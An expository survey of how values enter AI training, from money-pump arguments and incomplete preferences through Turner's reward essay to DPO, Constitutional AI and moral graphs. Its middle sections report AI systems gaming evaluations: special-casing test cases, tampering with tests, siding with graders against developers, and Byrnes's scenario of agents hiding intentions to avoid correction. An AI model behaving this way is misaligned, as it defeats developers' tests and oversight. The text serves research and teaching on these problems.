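Many decision theorists hold that a rational agent must have complete preferences, because otherwise someone could exploit it. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends this view in detail. Suppose Ines has an offer of A+, teaching with the raise, and a recruiter offers to swap it for B, the ship. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. The recruiter then offers to swap B for A, teaching without the raise, and she may accept again because she doesn't prefer B to A. She now has A, although she prefers A+ and could have kept it. If she pays the recruiter €100 to get the raise back, he can start again.

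Some AI safety researchers have argued, from what they call coherence theorems, that capable AI systems might develop complete preferences, and perhaps maximize expected utility, because agents that don't would lose resources. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replied that no theorem establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, describes agents that satisfy its axioms, but gives no reason to think that other agents will be worse off for violating them.

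Thornley also argued that an agent can escape the pump without completing its preferences, as long as it never chooses an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. After Ines swaps A+ for B, she refuses the recruiter's offer of A, because A is worse than the A+ she turned down. She still has no preference between A and B, and would choose freely between them if she had never been offered A+.

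Gustafsson's argument depends on the assumption that a rational choice takes into account only the options still ahead. If so, Ines may accept A even though she once had A+. The assumption is natural for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because it can't change the past. But an agent with incomplete preferences could avoid the loss by considering the options it has already given up, so a defender of such preferences has little reason to accept the assumption. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version of this defence, with a rule under which such agents avoid these losses.

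John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) made a different argument for completeness in *Why Not Subagents?*. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and can veto any change. Suppose Ines's committee has one member for security and one for adventure, and a coin toss decides her first job. On heads she starts as a teacher, which scores 6 for security and 2 for adventure, and can move to a job that scores 3 and 10. On tails she starts as an engineer, which scores 2 and 6, and can move to a job that scores 10 and 3. The security member vetoes the move on heads and the adventure member vetoes it on tails, so the expected scores are 4 and 4. If the members agree before the toss to allow both moves, the expected scores rise to 6.5 and 6.5. Both members gain, so the committee has a reason to commit to the agreement, and afterwards it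 acts as though it had an exchange rate between security and adventure.

This argument is better than the money pump because it does not require a recruiter or forbid the agent from considering its past choices. But the agent has to foresee the choices and be able to keep to the agreement. Where it has not foreseen a choice, its preferences can stay incomplete. The argument also does not determine a single exchange rate, since many agreements could leave both members better off.

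Thornley has a practical reason for defending incomplete preferences. He proposes training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they won't give anything up to affect the off switch. An agent that assigns each outcome a single number could be indifferent between an earlier and a later shutdown, but unlike with Ines, a small improvement to either one would make it prefer that one.

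Even a successful argument for completeness would show only that people should have complete preferences, not that they already do. After hearing about the coin toss, Ines might decide that she ought to settle on an exchange rate between security and adventure. Once she did, she would have a ranking, but a machine couldn't have learned it from her earlier choices because it didn't exist when she made them.

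## Reward as a training signal instead of a statement of values

Ines has no exchange rate between security and adventure, but an engineer who trains an assistant for her by reinforcement learning still has to supply a reward. This is a serious problem if the reward must represent what Ines values, but a smaller one if it is only a way to change how the assistant behaves. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued for the second view in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

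### What one update does

Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods, a family of RL algorithms that adjust the policy directly. Let π_θ(a|s) be the probability that a network with parameters θ takes action a in state s. The network samples an action, receives a reward r, and the algorithm changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

where η is the learning rate. The gradient term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the sampled action more likely. The same rule applies to language models, where the action is a whole response. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the reward in that case as weighting "a direction that makes the sampled response more likely".

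Suppose a robot can pick up a piece of litter or leave it. Its network has one parameter for each action, both equal to 0, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its parameter, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The robot happens to pick up the litter, and a person gives it a reward of 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the action it took and −0.5 for the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of picking up litter rises to

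$$\frac{e^{0.05}}{e^{0.05} + e^{-0.05}} \approx 0.525$$

A reward of −1 would have lowered the probability of picking up litter to about 0.475, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing. A reward of 10 with a learning rate of 0.01 would have produced the same network as a reward of 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. The updated network has no record of the reward, only slight changes to two parameters. It is a little more likely to pick up litter, but it does not store the goal of receiving a 1.

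Rewards also don't have to measure how good each action is. Rewards of 1 for picking up litter and 0 for leaving it change the network, on average, exactly as much as rewards of 0 and −1.

### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A litter-collecting robot of this kind would press its own reward button and leave the litter on the ground. Turner claims that agents trained by deep RL will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also claims that reward shapes the network and does not express how good an outcome is, so it is not a kind of utility function.

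He supports the first claim with an example much like the litter robot. A person presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. If the robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, training has no such motive to strengthen. Later, the robot may learn what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, which puts no trash in the can, so a robot that wants to put trash in the can has a reason to leave the button alone.

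RL textbooks contain theorems showing that certain algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return, which seems to contradict Turner. He replies that these theorems assume the agent explores thoroughly. If they described people, everyone would travel to the other side of the world to take a very rewarding drug found there. An AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so nobody builds one that explores that thoroughly.

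Another objection is that training selects systems for high reward and should therefore produce systems that seek it. Turner points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for any trait that goes along with reward during training. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours robots that seek red objects as strongly as robots that seek reward.

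Some commenters on the essay thought Turner had overstated his case. One argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. Suppose the person presses the button whenever the floor looks clean. A robot that pushes litter under the mat earns as much as one that carries it to the bin, and it finishes sooner. Unless the reward matches the task perfectly, training should favour robots that work out what the person will reward. Others accepted Turner's point but said it was not new, because the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* had already warned that a trained system may pursue something other than the objective used to train it.

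The effect of a reward depends on what the network is computing when the reward arrives. Suppose a robot's network scores each action by adding up weighted internal signals, and a reward raises each signal's weight in proportion to how active the signal was. If "there is litter here" was active and "this will earn a reward" was not, only the first gains weight. If both were equally active, both gain equally, even though the robot's action and reward are the same in both cases. In 2022, Turner saw no more reason to expect a network to think about reward early in training than to think about the colour of the walls. He has since conceded that he had not understood how language models differ. They start RL after learning from vast amounts of human text, which includes a lot about tests, grades and rewards, so RLHF may well strengthen thoughts of this kind.

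### Two jobs for one function

Turner's second claim doesn't depend on how that dispute ends. Butlin (2021) says in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that a reward function has two roles in standard RL theory. It defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximizes reward, and it describes the feedback the agent receives. A designer usually writes one function for both purposes, but the best function for one may be a poor choice for the other.

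For example, a designer wants a robot to get from one end of a corridor to the other. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise defines the task exactly. But if the robot can plan only one step ahead, every step looks equally good until it is next to the goal, so it will wander. If the designer instead gives it 1 for every step forwards and −1 for every step back, it walks straight to the end. The designer cares only about whether the robot arrives, but rewarding the steps makes it more likely to arrive.

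Turner cites reward shaping, which adds bonuses of this kind, as the most prominent counterexample to the view that a reward states what someone ultimately wants. The shaped reward in the two-state example might describe a person incorrectly and still be an ideal training signal.

Other researchers separate the training signal from the target by treating the reward as evidence about the target. In slides from 2026, De Font Reaulx contrasts the standard framework, in which the reward is both the training signal and the target, with one in which a hidden quantity sets the target and reward signals are observations of that quantity. Assistance games already work roughly like the second.

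### Do people have reward functions?

Butlin takes seriously the possibility that people have reward functions in their brains, which an AI might learn instead of inferring a reward from choices. People don't perceive reward itself, so he defines a person's reward function by its role in learning, as an innate disposition to treat some stimuli as good or bad when learning what else to value. Food, sex and some social interactions would count as positive, and injury and illness as negative. Ice cream, books and particular friendships would not be in the function, because people have to learn to value them. Nadia's reward function would cover food, and she would have learned to like cake from it.

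One could call these innate values the most fundamental, since a person learns all the others from them. Butlin asks whether they would make a good target for alignment. He judges a target by whether a life that scores highly on it would be good for the person living it.

He finds some grounds for optimism. If social reward requires real friendships and family relationships, a high-reward life would contain them, along with plenty of food and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement, unless progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers think.

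He also gives three reasons for doubt:

- In standard RL, the reward reaches the agent from outside, but the brain has to generate its own reward signals from what a person sees and feels. On this view, an AI could give someone a high-reward life by stimulating their brain.
- Nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, the best life by this measure might be spent in the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which supplies pleasant experiences of things that never happen.
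- Most researchers accept that the brain has several systems for learning values. If these use different reward functions, a person has no single one, and if RL is a poor model of human choice, a person may have none.

Butlin's argument is conceptual, and he leaves the facts about the brain open. But his definition separates a person's reward function from most of what we usually call values. Ruth learned to value her promises to Tom, so a machine that served only her innate reward function could ignore that loyalty.

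### The same reward and different dispositions

If a reward strengthens whatever led to it, two systems could give the same answers, receive the same reward, and still end up with different dispositions. Recent experiments have tested this with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, such as by writing code that recognizes the test cases and gives correct results only for them.

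In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had one incorrect test case. A program could pass every test only by handling the incorrect one as a special case. When told to make sure it passed the tests, even if this meant special-casing the solution, the model special-cased 28% of the time. The researchers discarded every special-cased solution, kept 146 honest ones, and trained the model on these in two ways, once with the instruction still in the prompt and once without it.

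Training reduced hacking when the instruction was kept and significantly increased it when the instruction was removed, even though every final answer in the training data was honest. The likely reason is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. With the instruction removed, the model learned to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to. The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it.

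Turner considers this a success for his 2022 view, but some readers disagreed. One pointed out that the experiment tests only the strengthening of reasoning that a model writes down, which is different from strengthening the computation inside the network that produced it. The experiment also used a small dataset and essentially one kind of task, and the researchers say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

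"Inoculation prompting" works in the opposite direction. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, and they remove it afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied this at the same time, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Both groups fine-tuned models on supplied answers, which follows the update rule above with the reward fixed at 1. *Countdown-Code* (2026) covers a case with RL, in which the model is rewarded for passing a test that it can also tamper with.

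| Experiment | Behaviour during training | Instruction added during training | Behaviour without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues | Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that works only on that test | More correct code and less hacking than after ordinary training |
| Tan and colleagues | Maths answers in Spanish and in capitals | Always speak Spanish | English, often in capitals |
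| Tan and colleagues | Code with security flaws | Be a malicious, evil assistant | Still flawed code, but far fewer harmful answers on other subjects |
| *Countdown-Code* | Tampering in nearly 100% of cases | A remark that the test will pass | Almost no tampering |

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the whole network. When the litter robot picks up litter with probability 0.5, the gradient for that action is 0.5. When the probability is already 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, and the same reward changes the parameter by a fiftieth as much. Similarly, if an instruction already makes a model speak Spanish, rewarding it for speaking Spanish changes it little.

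In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on them answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues paired only the Spanish answers with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to answer reliably in French.

The method is brittle. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer was always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this, but "respond as if" worked much less well. The researchers add on Anthropic's alignment blog that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Tan and colleagues found that prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broadly harmful behaviour in an inoculated model.

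*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models which learned to hack also became more misaligned on other measures, while inoculated models, which were told during that training that hacking was acceptable, scored about the same as models that never hacked. Telling a model this at another time is apparently not enough. The paper also describes training a model on invented documents so that it would believe reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief even under adversarial questioning, but the belief did not protect it from the wider misalignment.

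Training before RL also matters. According to the abstract of *Countdown-Code*, a model can pick up reward hacking when as little as 1% of its earlier fine-tuning data contains it. All these results are evidence against inferring a trained system's values from its reward function. Training with a perfect reward function for Ines could still produce a bad assistant, while training with a crude one might produce a good assistant if the engineer controls what else the system learns.

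### Systems that aim at the reward

Evidence for Turner's critics has also become stronger. A model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separated the two by training models on synthetic documents that led them to believe that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. It then measured whose preferences each model followed.

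They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. The snapshots often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and tended to do so more as training went on. In a separate test with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in favour of the grader was 33% for the unmodified model and 86% for a version trained to hack rewards.

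This is close to Turner's own test of a reward optimizer, and it is the best evidence that his first claim fails for some language models. But the models were unfinished and had no safety training, and "often" is weaker than the "reliably" in his definition. The mechanism he described could also explain the result, if RL strengthened thoughts about graders that the models had already learned from text. His second claim still holds, because a model that sides with the grader against its developers is pursuing a reward that doesn't express what the developers wanted.

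### Rewards that adapt to the user

Turner limited his essay to algorithms that don't plan with a model of the world. An agent that predicts the consequences of possible plans and compares them by expected reward comes much closer to aiming at reward. David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents that learn mostly from their own experience to dominate, and in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) they sketch how users could direct such agents. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of RL agents, quotes their proposal at length in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

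Silver and Sutton acknowledge that one fixed reward would not give users a general-purpose assistant. They suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and returns a reward suited to the user's goal. The reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The system would then use the user's reported satisfaction to adjust the reward function over time and correct mistakes. The reward can therefore change and isn't meant as a permanent statement of the user's values, but it must track what the user wants closely enough for an agent to maximize it safely.

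Byrnes objects that an agent could raise a user's step count by forcing them to exercise under threat of death or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, and could increase their sleep with drugs. Silver and Sutton would presumably correct such behaviour when they saw it, and Byrnes agrees that stopping an agent and changing its reward works well today. He expects this kind of correction to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee it and avoid it, for example by hiding its intentions.

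The agent might also end up wanting something other than its reward. Planning agents usually judge a plan with a learned value function, an estimate of future reward, and receive the reward itself only after they have acted. Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug, which many people avoid even though taking it would be highly rewarding, because they have learned to value not being addicted. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function. We approve when people do this, but a designer may not want an agent to edit its reward function.

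Byrnes thinks this plan will almost certainly produce agents that are secretly indifferent to people, unless someone invents new techniques. His argument is about powerful agents that don't yet exist, so nobody can test it directly. He does not extend it to current language models. Because they acquire most of their behaviour from human text, he regards their kindness as some evidence of good dispositions.

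He agrees with Turner that a reward function causes an agent's motives rather than describing them, and concludes that researchers should study which rewards produce which motives. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion to his call for a field devoted to this question, he criticizes rewards that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and its effects on the world. Under such a reward, the agent can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for being caught lying, so he expects it to learn to avoid being caught.

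Byrnes thinks human social drives work differently. A person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will discover, which suggests that the brain's reward system responds partly to what the person is thinking. An artificial version would need access to the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know in detail how this part of the human reward system works, and his account is a hypothesis.

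He also describes a trade-off in how long to train. If training goes on too long, the agent's motives fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits every error in the function. If training stops too early, the agent may apply a half-formed motive to new situations in ways that nobody intended. He thinks stopping all learning at a fixed time is too crude. He would rather limit certain kinds of updates in certain situations, but he has no general rule for choosing them.

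## Training with preferences or principles but no separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on human comparisons with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning (RL). Other developers start from written principles instead of comparisons. These methods test whether researchers treat values as a reward function only because RL algorithms need one. If so, they should drop the reward function when a simpler method works without it.

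### From the RLHF objective to a simpler loss

Once engineers have a reward model r, RLHF adjusts a language model π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt and y is an answer that the model writes. The reference model π_ref is usually the fine-tuned version that the engineers start from. The KL term is the penalty for drifting from the reference, and β sets its size. Because text consists of separate words, engineers can't simply follow the gradient of this objective. They use RL instead, which requires sampling and scoring new answers throughout training.

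Rafailov and colleagues begin from a known result, which is that this maximization has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an amount that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often, and 73% of raters prefer answer A. The Bradley–Terry model then scores A about 1.0 above B. The best model gives answer A 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% of the time with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1. The raters' preferences are the same in all three cases, so the engineer's choice of β determines how often the model gives answer A.

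Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the term cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. This leaves a loss that contains only the two language models:

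$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the loss engineers use to fit a reward model, with a log-ratio in place of the score. Training raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones.

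How much a comparison changes the model depends on how wrong the current scores are. In the example, training settles once A scores 1.0 above B. Each comparison that A won then pushes A up with a weight of 0.27, and each one that B won pushes B up with a weight of 0.73. A won 73% of the comparisons and B won 27%, so the pushes cancel. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without these weights could make the language model degenerate.

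### What disappeared and what stayed

Direct preference optimization (DPO) eliminates the separate reward network, the RL algorithm and the repeated sampling. It keeps the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, the reference model and β. It also keeps a reward, but one that is implicit in the language model, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

In the example, with β = 0.5, the trained model gives answer A 88% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference model. A's hidden reward is therefore 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.5), or about 0.28, and B's is 0.5 × ln(0.12/0.5), or about −0.71. The gap is about 1.0, as it would be in a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of this form. The two can differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and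 this difference changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

DPO therefore also has the problems that the loss causes, such as ranking answers by the Borda count when raters disagree. In the three-answer example from the section on human feedback, the fitted scores put B above A although 60% of raters prefer A. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.5, a model trained perfectly by DPO will answer B 63% of the time and A 34% of the time.

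With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for those from PPO, the usual RL algorithm. In direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. However, the largest models tested had 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues also left open how DPO behaves when training exploits errors in the learned preferences. They suspected that a slight drop in performance late in one run might be an example.

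"Direct Preference Optimization" describes standard practice as "coercing the preference learning problem into a standard RL setting" so that engineers can use existing algorithms. The criticism is of RL, and the paper still derives its loss from the assumption that a hidden reward generates people's choices. At least in this case, the method drops RL but keeps the reward framing.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about DPO in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 alignment papers and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximization, and 79% never defined values. These shares are probably higher than in alignment research as a whole, because the sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training with human preferences. Pairs of annotators agreed 84% of the time about utility maximization,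 but only 53% of the time about whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin.

### Principles that become scores

DPO still relies on comparisons, and nobody can read tens of thousands of them and say what behaviour they favour overall. *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), replaced the human comparisons about harm with about ten principles in plain English. An earlier Anthropic assistant had often refused to discuss controversial questions because raters had rewarded evasive answers. With written principles, researchers can change such behaviour by editing a sentence instead of collecting new labels.

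Training has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers instruct the model to criticize its answer against a principle and then rewrite it. After several rounds with different principles, they fine-tune a model on the final rewrites. Because the model learns from examples, this stage needs no score for how good an answer is.

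The second stage does need a reward model. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the one that better follows a principle. The reward model is trained on a mixture of these choices and human comparisons of helpfulness, and its score is then used as the reward for RL. This puts harm and helpfulness on one scale, but nobody has specified how much help justifies how much harm. That tradeoff depends partly on the mixture of data.

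Human raters preferred the Constitutional AI assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. Bai and colleagues had told the raters to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favored an assistant trained to explain its refusals. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested how few principles are enough, including a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". A reward model based on that principle again supplied the reward for RL. When the only principle is one sentence, the score depends almost entirely on how the judging model interprets it.

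Companies have since published much longer documents. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a developer and a user ask for different things. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that explains the reasons for its guidance. Anthropic said its models use the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. Such rankings can provide the comparisons for training a reward model or for DPO.

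OpenAI described deliberative alignment in December 2024. The method teaches a model the text of a safety policy. A model with the policy in its prompt reasons about requests and answers them, and a judging model that can also see the policy filters out poor examples. Engineers then train on the remaining examples without the policy in the prompt, so the model learns to recall and apply it. In a final stage, they use RL with the judging model's grade as the reward. In the experiment by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, a similar difference between the prompts used to generate examples and to train on them taught GPT-4o-mini to think about passing tests.

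Developers can also write a rubric, a list of criteria with points. Suppose Ruth has promised to help Tom move and asks a chatbot whether she may skip it for a concert. The rubric gives 3 points for mentioning that Tom has planned his day around her promise, 2 for suggesting that she ask him to release her from it, and −4 for ordering her to do anything. A language model decides which criteria each answer meets. An answer that meets the first two scores 5, and one that mentions Tom's plans but orders her to go scores −1. The rubric includes some of the reasons that a simple preference comparison omits, but its author has to decide how many points to give each one.

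| Method | What people supply | Where the single score appears | What the score stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Comparisons | In the ratio between the trained model and the reference model | How strongly raters' choices favour an answer |
| Constitutional AI | Principles, and comparisons of helpfulness | In the reward model used in the second stage | A language model's reading of the principles, mixed with raters' views on helpfulness |
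| Deliberative alignment | A safety policy | In the judging model's grade during RL | How well an answer follows the policy, according to the judge |
| Rubrics | Criteria with points | In the sum of the points | Which criteria the judge thinks an answer meets, weighted by the rubric's author |

A grade for following a policy is a narrower measure than a reward meant to represent what a person values. The model will still learn to score well with the judge, so the judge's mistakes matter in the same way as a reward model's.

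### What plain text leaves open

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that unstructured text is a poor basis for reasoning about values. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help them learn, and explaining the ideas might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which response to choose, so the model has to interpret it again in every new situation. If developers add "but be safe" after something goes wrong, the model might start refusing all medical questions, which nobody could have predicted from the two instructions. The paper compares such principles to a programming language without a type system, which would catch certain errors before a program runs.

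They also worry about what people put into the written principles. A public consultation on principles for a chatbot produced the statement "The AI should be fun". Other people contribute political slogans, which may summarize a considered position or only signal which side the contributor is on.

Edelman and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often models interpret the same principle inconsistently. The objection applies most clearly to short lists like the one from 2022. A document with priorities, reasons and worked cases has more structure, but readers still have to trust that a model interprets it as its developers intended.

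### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to give values a definite format based on what people pay attention to when they make a choice. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects what the person cherishes. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of criteria of this second kind that a person uses together, and they write each value on a "values card".

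A single word, such as "honesty", can cover several cards. One person who values honesty pays attention to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel sincere. A card for Ruth might include "plans that people have made because of what I told them". If Tom's brother offers to do the lifting, this criterion no longer favours carrying boxes.

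The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider, and asked about their own choices if they answered with a rule or slogan. For example, people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" went on to discuss finding mentors with more life experience. About 97% of participants finished with a card.

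Participants then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another. For each story, they said whether the person had become wiser. Here, "wiser" meant that the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it against something else, so the person no longer needed the old one in that context. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

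To find the best value for each context, they used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that many other arrows point to. If people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, then D also gets some of the credit that A received. "Informed Autonomy", the value stated most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing experts beforehand, though the result covers only one value in one scenario.

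Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Their answers did not depend on how ideological their first message had been. These are good results for a consultation on such divisive questions. But the researchers prompted GPT-4 to write stories in which the changes would seem like gains in wisdom, so the stories may account for some of the agreement. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say more work is needed to find out how easily a story can sway participants.

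The moral graph is much easier to check than a set of comparisons because people can read the cards and trace each arrow to the votes behind it. But the method depends on language models to interview participants, merge similar cards, write the stories and recognize which context applies. It also turns values into numbers twice. First, PageRank scores every value in a context, so it ranks even pairs that no participant compared. Then a designer has to train a model, and Klingefjord and colleagues define an alignment target as something developers can turn into an objective function.

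The researchers suggest two ways to train a model on the graph. People or a language model could rate how well each answer follows the winning card for its context, or engineers could fit a reward model to answers ranked by their cards' positions in the graph. The researchers left the training for later work, so their evidence covers what people thought of the graph, not how a model trained on it would behave. They expect less over-optimization than with a single goal, because each value applies only in its own context, but they accept that it could still happen within a context. For example, an assistant trained on Ruth's card might learn to mention other people's plans in every answer about promises, whether or not they matter.

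### Thick models and the norms of a role

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later joined Zhi-Xuan and others in writing *Full-Stack Alignment*, which presents the moral graph as an example of a broader class, "thick models of value". These models restrict what can count as a value without saying which values people should hold, much as a grammar restricts sentences without dictating what people say. The restrictions can apply to several things:

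- what the value is about, so that a mere means such as "acquiring wealth" does not qualify
- its connection to practice, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community accepts it
- its fitness, for example whether it holds up from many points of view or whether people can justify it to each other
- how it changes, so that a new value replaces an old one only if it corrects an error or omission.

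Edelman and colleagues argue that people who work with preferences already rely on such restrictions. An economist who ignores choices made under addiction needs a view of what addiction is. A researcher testing whether someone has integrity must ask about particular conflicts, such as between truth and kindness, and can't choose the right questions without already understanding integrity.

Their argument shows that some theory of value is unavoidable, but not which one to use. A filter that keeps out slogans could also keep out a sincere conviction that doesn't fit the format. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. In one of their proposals, an intermediary representing thousands of customers would pay companies according to how much they contribute to the customers' flourishing. This would be better than paying for screen time, but it needs a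 measure of flourishing that is easy to handle mathematically and hard to manipulate. Companies would then have a reason to optimize that measure, as they now optimize screen time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change what the judgments are about. They think an AI system should follow the norms of its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A narrow tool would have to meet the standards of its task, and a general assistant would have to live up to an ideal of a good assistant. For example, a rater could judge whether an answer gives someone considering emigration the relevant facts and leaves the decision to them. The rater wouldn't need a view on whether that person should emigrate.

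This proposal is the easiest to combine with existing methods. Engineers could fit a reward model to the raters' judgments, and its score would represent how well an answer fits the role. The proposal would also avoid some of the disagreement between raters, because people with different preferences can agree on what a translator or an assistant should do.

The difficulty is then in agreeing on the norms and applying them to unexpected cases. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur as a sign of identity, under a rule meant to protect them. They suggest that moderators could work out which rules the affected people would agree to, which again depends on how well a model can predict people's reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue briefly about many topics and say that they don't mean any of their arguments to be decisive.

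### Reasons and named values inside an RL agent

The remaining proposals keep reinforcement learning but change what the agent represents. Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, and the agent could knock them into the river. People also sometimes fall in, and they drown unless the agent rescues them.

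The agent has a ranked set of default rules. Under one rule, a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and under another, a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past. When the agent can't obey both, the higher-ranked rule overrides the other. The agent learns the rules from a "moral judge" who corrects it case by case. If it ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds that rule.

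The agent enforces the rules with separate parts. A "shield" can block any action that would push someone into the river. Rescuing someone is a skill, so a neural network learns it through RL, with a reward for that task. Rewards therefore train the agent's skills, while the rules determine what it ought to do. A ranking of rules can also give one goal strict priority over another, which a single Markov reward generally can't.

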